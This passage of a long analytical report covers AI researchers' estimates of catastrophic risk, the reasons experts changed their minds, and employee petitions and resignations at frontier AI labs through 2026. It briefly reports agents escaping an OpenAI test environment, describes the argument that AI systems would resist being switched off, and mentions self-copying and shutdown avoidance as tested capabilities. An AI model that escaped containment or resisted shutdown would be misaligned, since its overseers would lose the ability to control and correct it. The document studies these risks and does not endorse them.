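All of these researchers answered before the incidents of summer 2026. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and almost 40 percent thought development of the most advanced systems should slow down, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), apparently describing the same poll in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, put the share who wanted to slow or stop at more than half. That share is well above the 34 percent of 2024 and may reflect a real change after the incidents. But a poll of 103 people has a margin of error of about ten points even with a random sample, and Cybernews asked about frontier systems,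 while AI Impacts had asked about AI in general.

### Do people with more at stake report less risk?

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, cited by Portfolio, 56 percent of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Bias from pay and careers could explain the gap, but so could selection, since people who dislike a technology rarely build a career on it. Experts may also know more about AI.

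A comparison with professional forecasters gives the opposite result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament on existential risks that included superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent. The median AI expert in the tournament put it at 3 percent, about eight times as high. Superforecasters have no special stake in AI, so pay cannot explain why they were so much less worried. Experts on AI risk may have entered the field because they were already worried.

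Neither comparison isolates lab employees. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 survey probably under-represents frontier lab researchers, because their companies now publish less at the conferences it drew its list from. Even comparing industry with academia would be a crude test, because "industry" includes engineers at banks and car makers, and many professors consult for AI companies or own shares in them.

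The available evidence from the labs is a set of public statements, mostly from people who work on safety. In autumn 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published filmed interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about half. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists a higher figure from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

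Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and admits that people with something to say were more likely to accept and that safety teams are over-represented, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Mary Phuong of DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. The interviews show that some employees hold high estimates, but they cannot show what the average employee thinks, and more interviews found in the same way would not change that.

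The missing survey matters because insiders give different accounts of what their colleagues believe. leogao guesses that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff do not seriously expect extinction, while Samuel Marks says that the most senior people at Anthropic worry most. Both could be right, since the companies recruit differently. If Marks is right, the people with the largest holdings would also be the most worried, and the simplest version of the bias argument would fail at Anthropic. Employees deciding whether to sign an open letter also need to know what their colleagues think.

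Such a survey would be difficult but possible. To detect a drop from 51 to 41 percent in the share of people who put the risk at 10 percent or more, researchers would need answers from about 390 people in each group. At AI Impacts' response rate, that means inviting some 3,900 lab employees, a number equal to nearly three quarters of Anthropic's workforce. The survey would have to include several labs, and staff would have to trust that their employer could never see their answers. A company could organise its own survey more easily, but the results would be less credible.

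### Which arguments researchers accept

In 2016 AI Impacts and its collaborators had researchers read part of an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell argues that a very capable machine will sacrifice anything its stated goal leaves out. For example, if engineers ask it to cure a disease but forget to mention patients' consent, it has no reason to respect that consent. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that about 70 percent of the researchers agreed that the argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance. Yet 63 percent thought that working on it was less valuable at the time than working on other problems in AI, and only 8 percent thought it more valuable. These views were consistent if the researchers expected such machines to be many decades away.

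Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, looked more closely at why people accept or reject these arguments. In early 2022 Gates held video calls of 40 to 60 minutes with 97 AI researchers, most of whom had papers at two major conferences. In each call Gates put forward the claims that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off, since they can't achieve their goals once they are off. *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* (2023), an analysis by Maheen Shermohammed and Gates, found the researchers fairly evenly split on both claims.

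Those who rejected the first claim often said that engineers would solve the problem during normal development, or that testing would catch it before release. Some pointed out that people also fail to do what others want, and that society copes. The most common objections to the second claim were that nobody would give a machine a goal with such side effects and that people would be watching it. Seventeen said they worried more about people misusing AI. About a fifth of the researchers thought that AI with general human abilities would never arrive, which made both claims irrelevant to them.

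Most of these objections are predictions about engineering and can turn out wrong. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 did so despite testing and supervision. This gives researchers who relied on those two safeguards in 2022 some reason to reconsider, and more reason than it gives those who relied on the comparison with human society.

Gates and the machine-learning researcher Collin Burns then tested written versions of the arguments. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), they asked 28 researchers who had published at conferences to rate eight introductions to AI safety by how much they liked each one, agreed with it and learned from it. The researchers preferred technical writing by people in their own field. Their favourite was a series of essays by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, on how AI systems change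 in kind as they grow. Russell's text ranked in the middle. A long report by Carlsmith came last, although many specialists regard it as the most careful statement of the case.

The study was a pilot, and 28 people are too few to rank eight texts reliably. It also measured approval rather than persuasion. Readers may like an essay because it requires little of them, and may be more disturbed by one they rate badly.

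Many researchers reject the case for risk without knowing it well. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. This idea is the second claim that Gates put to researchers. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

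Field suggests that communication should start by explaining the basic concepts. That would help if people are unconcerned because they don't know the concepts, but they may instead not have read about the danger because they think it is imaginary. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from a survey taken at one moment, but they can test this by surveying sceptics before and after having them study the case for risk.

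### Weeks of argument between people who disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute ran something close to that experiment in 2023 with 22 people, half seriously concerned about AI and half sceptical. The concerned participants were all specialists in the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over several weeks they read the best material from both sides, questioned each other and tried to explain the other side's position. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports the results.

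At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1 percent. At the end, the medians were 20 percent and 0.12 percent, still more than a factor of 150 apart.

The sceptics had by then spent far longer on the arguments than nearly anyone in Field's survey, so ignorance was not the explanation. The two groups also largely agreed on how capable AI would become, with both putting the chance that it would surpass human performance before the end of the century at around 90 percent. A later panel run by the same institute also suggests that people can expect rapid progress without expecting disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the panel's median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software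 tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than its median expert.

Part of the disagreement was about timing. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, the sceptics' median was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent. The rest seemed to come from general assumptions about how the world works. Sceptics thought that drastic changes usually take longer than people predict and that societies respond to threats as they appear. The concerned group thought the arrival of something more intelligent than humans was different enough from past events to make history a poor guide.

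The organisers also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates and bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether an outside evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point. That figure is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each seemed in 2023, so a surprising answer could have a larger effect. Asking the same 22 people whether the incidents of 2026 changed their estimates would now be more useful than surveying new people.

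The experiment had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so we cannot infer from it how a typical researcher responds to argument. Both sides also had something to lose by changing their minds, because superforecasters had built their reputations on caution about dramatic predictions and several of the concerned participants worked on AI risk for a living. But the result is consistent with the institute's larger tournament in 2022, in which experts and superforecasters barely converged after 169 people argued for months, with prizes for accuracy and good explanations. It is also consistent with what happened at the debating tournaments.

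Public events are a poor substitute, because the people who come already hold strong opinions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before anyone spoke, the mean estimated probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 percent, three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. We can learn little from such an audience about persuading an engineer whose estimate starts at 2 percent.

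So argument alone seems to have little effect on people who have made up their minds. It may have more effect on those who have never considered the question, like some of the researchers Gates interviewed, and new evidence may have more effect than argument on both groups. The dates in the AI Impacts table moved most between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when they became twelve years earlier, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys. Yet the median risk stayed at 5 percent. Seeing a surprisingly capable model convinced researchers that powerful AI would come sooner, but not, by itself, that it would be more dangerous.

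### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, are the best-known researchers to have changed their minds about the dangers of AI. Hinton left Google in May 2023, at age 75, after working there part-time for a decade. He told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed that.

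In an interview with MIT Technology Review that month, Hinton said he had long assumed that artificial networks were a poor imitation of the brain and that making them more like brains would improve them. By early 2023 he suspected that they might already learn better than brains do. The largest language models had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain but contained far more knowledge than any one person has. Also, if a thousand copies of a model each learn something different, every copy can have all of it at once, whereas people have to teach each other slowly. He concluded that digital minds could overtake biological ones, and much sooner than he had thought.

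Hinton said he left Google so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering how his words affected the company, which he thought had behaved responsibly. He also said he was old enough to retire. His view has stayed roughly the same since. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but insisted that nobody knows how to calculate the probability, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

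Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had no lab shares to protect, but by his own account he knew the arguments for years without taking them seriously enough. He had read *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book about the control of AI, and some of his students had raised the subject with him. But he assumed human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and concentrated on what the technology could do for medicine and the climate. Because of ChatGPT, he concluded in the winter of 2022–23 that human-level AI might be only years away. He also began to wonder whether his young grandson would have a normal life in twenty years.

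In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* and in later interviews, Bengio has tried to explain why he took so long to confront these risks. He thinks that researchers want to feel good about their work, and that they find it painful to disagree with friends and colleagues or to consider that their life's achievement might do great harm. These motives can affect researchers who own no shares in AI companies.

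Both men say new evidence changed their minds more than any new argument did. Russell had made his case in public by 2014, but neither acted on it until they had seen what large language models could do. That fits the survey results on timing. It would also suggest that campaigners should put less effort into writing better essays and more into demonstrating what current models do.

Two people's memories are weak evidence for that conclusion, however. People are often wrong about why they changed their minds, even when they are honest. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a test in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but they explained their choice by the knit or feel of the fabric, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered.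 Bengio may likewise remember ChatGPT and his grandson because they make sense as reasons, and give less weight to something duller, such as hearing a respected colleague admit to being worried.

People also misremember what they used to think. In a 1973 experiment, George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked students for their opinions on school busing, had a well-prepared student argue them out of those opinions, and then asked them to recall their original answers. Many recalled answers close to their new views. Some AI researchers may therefore have changed their minds without noticing. If so, counting only those who describe a conversion would miss the gradual changes and make changes of mind seem more dramatic than they usually are.

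The stories also come only from people who changed their minds. LeCun saw the same models as his two fellow laureates, spent more than a decade at Meta, and continued to dismiss the danger. Hinton worked for Google when he became alarmed, so working for a large technology company doesn't by itself explain LeCun's view. We can't tell from these three cases whether pay, temperament or a different judgement about language models made the difference. Records written beforehand, such as Carlsmith's essay on joining Anthropic, are better evidence than memories.

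### Belief and conduct

Hinton's case also shows how little one famous employee's change of mind may affect a company. Google released Gemini, its most capable model up to then, seven months after he left. Hinton had told the New York Times that he consoled himself with a familiar excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

Gates's interviews come closest to measuring how often a change of belief leads to action. About six months after the calls, Gates asked the researchers what effect the conversations had had. Of those who replied, 51 percent said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. So for every ten people who reported a change of belief, about three reported a change in what they did. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers were answering the person who had tried to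 interest them in the subject, nobody checked what they had done, and there was no comparison group that had talked to Gates about something else. For some of them, the new action may have been only reading a few papers.

A similar gap appears among researchers who study software engineering. Before a 2026 conference, organisers asked them what they feared for the next generation and what one change they would make to their field. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) reports that 31 percent mentioned AI among their fears, but only 7 percent mentioned it in the change they wanted. They were thinking mostly about the future of their profession, not extinction, and the limit of one change would have crowded out other worries. Still, many people can name a threat without knowing what they should do about it.

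Lab employees may also stay because they believe their work helps reduce the risk. Nanda says he would leave DeepMind if he did not believe that his work there directly reduced it. Evidence that the danger is greater than he thought would give him no reason to leave, and might persuade him that his work matters more. To change what someone in his position does, critics would have to convince him that his job does not help. None of the surveys or experiments has tested whether this is possible.

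## Petitions and other collective action by employees

Leo Szilard's petition of July 1945 almost certainly never reached the president, but staff at an AI company can put a letter in front of their chief executive and the newspapers on the same day. Since 2018 they have done so over military contracts, the firing of a chief executive and the speed of AI development, with results ranging from complete victory to no concession. The cases can be compared by what the staff demanded, how many signed and how senior they were, what they threatened, what the company did, and whether its response lasted.

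### Project Maven

Google was a contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In spring 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the work and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). They wanted Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for warfare. In June the company said it would let the contract lapse the following year. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that broke international norms. That autumn it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion.

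The petitioners got most of what they asked for, partly because Google's parent company, which took in more than $130 billion that year, had little military business to lose. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir. The protest therefore changed what Google did far more than what the armed forces could do, as the replaceability argument would predict.

In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind workers, roughly 5 percent of the lab, signed a letter urging Google to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. Nine months later, on 4 February 2025, Google published a revised version of its 2018 principles without the promises on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. Employees had won a published policy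 in 2018, but the company could rewrite it without asking them.

### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had said in a letter that they might leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The signatories included most of the senior managers and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, who had helped to remove Altman. Altman returned within five days and was still chief executive three years later. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board when he returned.

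The threat was believable because nearly everyone had signed and Microsoft had publicly offered them jobs at matching pay. They would have given up less by leaving than lab employees usually do. Staff who want their company to slow down are unlikely to get a similar offer, because a rival has nothing to gain from hiring hundreds of engineers who want to build less.

The staff also had a financial motive. OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. Investors were unlikely to pay that for a company whose staff had left, and the sale went ahead after Altman returned. But we can't tell from the letter how much the money mattered. More than nine in ten employees signed, including recent recruits with little or nothing to sell, so the signatures don't distinguish employees with large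 holdings from the rest. Loyalty to Altman would also explain why so many signed, as would anger at a board that had hardly explained its decision. Some employees later told reporters that they had felt pressure to sign and had never wanted to work at Microsoft.

The episode was only partly the defeat for caution that many people remember. A law firm's review concluded that the directors had acted after losing trust in Altman, not out of concern about the safety of the company's products. Still, the board belonged to a non-profit that was supposed to put humanity's interests ahead of investors', and the staff overruled it in less than a week. Employees of a frontier lab can evidently force its board to reverse a decision, but whether that makes the company more careful depends on what the employees want.

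### Google's Pentagon contract of 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused without guarantees that its models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In response, the government labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered its departments to stop using the company's models.

Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees then signed a joint letter calling for limits on military AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the letter accused officials of dividing the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The organisers were trying to solve the problem described by Granovetter's threshold model, in which people wait to act until enough others have. OpenAI signed a contract that same month.

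Google was the next company to negotiate. On 27 April more than 600 of its employees sent a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google would be unable to see how the armed forces used its models on secret networks, so only a refusal could guarantee against harmful uses (News India Times, *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*, reprinted from the Washington Post). According to the Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026), two-fifths of the first 560 or so signatories worked in Google's AI division and a similar share in its cloud business. About two-thirds gave their names, and more than 20 were directors or vice-presidents. The extracts that newspapers printed contain no threat to resign or stop work.

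Google signed the contract within hours. A decision that quick suggests that the executives had made up their minds before the letter arrived.

The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". It states that the models are not intended, and should not be used, for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. According to legal experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Google also gave up any right to veto lawful operations and agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought the terms were looser than OpenAI's, though he noted that OpenAI had published only a small part of its own contract.

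Google described the agreement as an amendment to an existing contract. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and planned to continue. Hassabis has said of the 2025 revision that "nothing's changed about our principles", and has defended working with governments as a way to help democratic values prevail. Google can also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted similar terms, and that the one company to refuse suffered heavily for it.

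In the first week of May, DeepMind staff in Britain tried a more durable method than a letter, asking Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The unions would represent about 1,000 people attached to the London office. According to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), the staff wanted Google to restore the 2018 pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. They also wanted the American and Israeli armed forces to stop using Google's AI. The CWU spoke of "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini.

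The union reported 98 percent support for the bid, but only its own members at DeepMind had voted, and it did not say how many there were. Google replied that the staff as a whole had not voted and that the request was at an early stage. The unions gave Google ten working days to recognise them or accept mediation, after which they could begin a legal process to compel recognition. Recognition would give staff a standing right to negotiate, which the petitioners of 2018 never had. But under British law that right would cover pay, hours and holidays, and Google would not have to bargain over its choice of customers.

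None of this ended the contract. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that staff were still resigning over it in October, including Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had criticised the company's response in April.

### Alex Turner's campaign

Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who resigned over the contract, had spent months trying to stop it by other means. He began in January with Google's sales of cloud services to immigration enforcement agencies. Google had already ignored a large petition on that subject, and he thought its executives had learned to withstand sit-ins, strikes and even mass resignations by ordinary engineers. But a few people at an AI company are very hard to replace, and he thought ten of them, or perhaps just one, could sway Pichai.

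Turner wanted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, to tell Pichai that he would leave if Google signed. Dean had spoken out against mass surveillance, and in 2018 he had signed a pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

Turner first tried to make sure that Dean would not feel alone. In late February he posted a message on an internal DeepMind channel urging the company to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. This gave him an easy way to find people who might be willing to sign a petition before many others had, and he contacted them privately about one addressed to Dean. It gathered more than 250 signatures in a day or two. Several senior employees also signalled that they would back Dean if he took a stand.

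In March, Dean, Turner and other researchers from rival labs signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Press reports that month said some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven after protests, and a former official said the brief had added to their worry that the company could back out again. If these accounts are right, the 2018 protests were still influencing a customer eight years later, after Google had deleted the pledge it made in response to them.

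Turner also used his holidays to write a 25-page proposal, so that anyone who confronted Pichai would have something specific to ask for. It would ban AI targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of civilians, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body, appointed by the chief scientist, would advise on contracts. The cloud business would hold two of the seats, and no review could delay a contract by more than ten days. Turner expected managers to break promises quietly and designed the scheme to make that harder. Executives could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI staff would reveal that they had. They could also abolish it, but only after giving notice and disclosing any breaches it had found.

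Dean met Turner for lunch in March but did not take up the idea of leading the review body. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to two senior policy staff. Their junior colleagues seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. According to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, the senior staff never gave him one. Meanwhile, other managers kept assuring him that Google would not sign such a contract. He learned from a private chat group that Google had signed one. Turner left on 9 June and published his account later that summer.

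Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, because such a threat should have won at least one binding clause. That inference is shaky because Google had just seen the government punish Anthropic and might have refused even if Dean had threatened to leave. By early August, it was known that Dean had left Google, although Pichai had tried to keep him. There is no public evidence that he left because of the contract. He left months after Google signed it, so his departure could not test Turner's idea that one irreplaceable person can stop a deal.

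Turner also argues against the broader belief that people with scruples should stay to keep "a seat at the table". He argues that Hassabis had such a seat during every negotiation, yet the contract still contained no binding concession to worried staff. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Nobody outside the negotiations can check that, which weakens the case for staying, since people can make the same claim however bad the result. Turner concludes that society cannot rely on individuals to stand firm and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

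### Has employee leverage declined since 2018?

Current and former Google staff told the reporter Nolan that employees have less power than they used to. One of them, Laura Nolan (not the reporter), had resigned over Project Maven. She said that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers, and that companies hope AI will replace some of their engineers. She also said that staff find it harder to organise because Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven.

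The 2026 letter drew fewer signatures than the 2018 Maven petition. The 4,000 people who signed in 2018 were nearly 5 percent of the roughly 85,000 who then worked for Google's parent company. The 2026 letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, or around 0.5 percent of some 190,000 employees. Secrecy and speed may account for much of the drop. The letter's organisers had days to collect signatures, rather than the months available for the Maven petition. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues had not heard of the contract or the letter, because Google never clearly announced that it was negotiating.

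Google's refusal to give way does not prove that its staff had less power, either. Another DeepMind researcher described employee pressure as making controversial projects too costly to be worth continuing. Suppose a protest would cost Google $100 million in departures and lost recruits. The company should give way if refusing the customer would cost it $50 million and hold out if refusing would cost $500 million, even though the employees are equally strong in both cases. Google risked a small contract in 2018, but in 2026 it risked a government order against its products, like the one Anthropic had recently faced, and would have given up business to rivals that had already signed.

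If layoffs were the main cause, the engineers who are hardest to replace should have kept their influence. About two-fifths of the early signatories worked in the AI division, whose staff are in fierce demand, yet they did no better than anyone else. This suggests that a weak job market mattered less than the fact that refusing now meant giving up more, or that the signatories did not threaten to leave.

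Events at OpenAI also make a steady decline in staff leverage hard to believe. Its staff forced out most of the board in 2023. When the company signed its own Pentagon contract in 2026, employees protested, at least one senior person resigned and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The customers may have mattered more than the staff. OpenAI seems easier to embarrass than Google because its users can leave quickly, and its employees' leverage may depend on that as much as on when they protest.

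### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest petition by lab employees about the speed of AI development appeared on 28 July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to back an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow every company at once, because competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

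*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved that day, shows 1,134 signatures: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and the rest from smaller groups. Simon Willison, a software developer, later reported a total of 1,324. Using rough staff numbers from LinkedIn, one observer estimated that nearly 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, repeated these figures and noted that the organisers seemed to have concentrated on senior people. He also noted that almost nobody from xAI had signed, although an agreement to slow down would have to include the company.

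Unlike the Google petitions, the signatories of this letter included people who help decide what their companies train: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory. Google employees had asked Pichai to give up business he wanted. The July letter came from managers and staff together and asked a government to act, so it provides little evidence about whether employees can change their employers' decisions. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous.

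Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, which did not require either company at the time to delay a model, spend money or name a level of danger at which it would stop. OpenAI said that AI development might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By helping to write the petition, OpenAI could make sure that its demands were acceptable to the company.

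Their support could hurt both companies later. They are now on record as saying that competition may push AI development beyond human control, and legislators can quote them. If governments build the tools, they may use them when a company would rather continue. But the companies could also gain. In the two months before the letter, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to stagger a release, with few published rules, according to Fortune (2026). Both companies might prefer a predictable system that applied to every competitor. Their support would make sense whether they were sincerely worried or only looking after their business.

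We would have learned more from a commitment that demanded more of the signatories. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented when he signed that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a response to the letter by the policy analysts Fist, Khan and colleagues, called for more public information about automated AI research and for technology to verify agreements between parties who do not trust each other. A lab could publish the information or fund work on verification without waiting for a law.

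Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the statement was "softpedaling". It opens by saying that a good future is "not guaranteed", which he thought an odd way to describe experts' estimates of between 2 percent and over 90 percent for the chance of destroying civilisation. Mowshowitz agreed that the danger was greater than the statement conveyed, but thought it was deliberately and rightly vague, because blunter wording would have attracted fewer and less senior signatories. Szilard softened his draft in 1945 for the same reason. The broad wording limits what we can infer from the signatures, since someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent could sign for the same reason as someone who puts it at 50 percent.

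The letter may have mattered most to the staff themselves. An engineer who had kept her worries private learned that her chief scientist shared some of them, which should make it easier for her to speak up next time. There is no good test of this yet. Jacob Coxon and Sofia Liguori both signed the letter and resigned within three months, but for different reasons, and either might have left anyway.

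The letter's effect on governments and training schedules is just as hard to trace. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), by 20 November California had unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs, and a revised bill in Congress covered catastrophic risks from self-improving AI. But the Hugging Face break-in became public in the same month as the letter and would have alarmed lawmakers anyway. The break-in is also the more obvious cause of that summer's training pauses.

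### The cases compared

| Case | Demand | Who signed | Threat | Response | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | End the contract; build no warfare technology | About 4,000 | Several resigned | Let the contract lapse; published a pledge | Pledge removed in February 2025 |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Reinstate Altman; directors to resign | Over 700 of about 770 | Leave for Microsoft | Altman returned; most directors left | Yes |
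| DeepMind letter, May 2024 | Drop military contracts | About 200 | None reported | No change | – |
| Google and the Pentagon, April 2026 | Refuse classified work | Over 600, later about 1,000; more than 20 directors and vice-presidents | None reported | Signed the contract within hours | Contract still in force in October |
| DeepMind union bid, May 2026 | Restore the pledge; ethics body; right to refuse work | 98% of voting union members, number unknown | Research strikes | Said the request was at an early stage | Contract still in force in October |
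| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US government to help build tools for slowing AI | 1,324, including a chief executive | None | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it | No company commitment to keep |

In the two cases where a petition moved a company, employees had either left or credibly threatened to. That pattern is suggestive, but six cases are few and not a random sample of what employees have tried. Outsiders mostly hear of a petition when it succeeds, is very large or leaks. The DeepMind letter of 2024 became public only because Time magazine reported it three months later, and Turner's petition to Dean was meant to stay private. Many failures must have gone unreported. Some successes must have too, such as when a manager drops a plan after ten people object in a meeting. We can therefore infer almost nothing from two successes in six about the odds facing the next group of employees.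 Estimating those odds would require a record of every petition that staff began, including the ones that never got beyond a shared document, and only the companies could compile it.

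## Resignations and public warnings by individuals

An employee who resigns in public does not need co-signers and can be blunter than a petition, which needs wording that a thousand colleagues will accept. Geoffrey Hinton used that freedom when he left Google, as did Alex Turner when he left DeepMind. The best-documented cases at OpenAI and Anthropic are those of five people who left between May 2024 and September 2026, for quite different reasons.

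### Jan Leike and the promised computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Press accounts often describe this as a fifth of all the company's computing power, which would have been a much bigger promise. If a company has 100 units of computing power when it makes such a promise and 400 a year later, it owes the team 20 units in all, or 5 percent of the later total. The four-year term also meant that OpenAI could give the team very little in the first year without clearly breaking its promise.

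Leike and Sutskever both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, and said he had reached a breaking point. His complaint about computing power was unusually specific for a public warning, but only OpenAI could check it against records of how much the team asked for and received.

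Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. That same week OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, saying it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". Safety researchers who sit with product teams may well have more influence on products. But once the team was gone, nobody outside OpenAI could tell which work the 20 percent was meant for.

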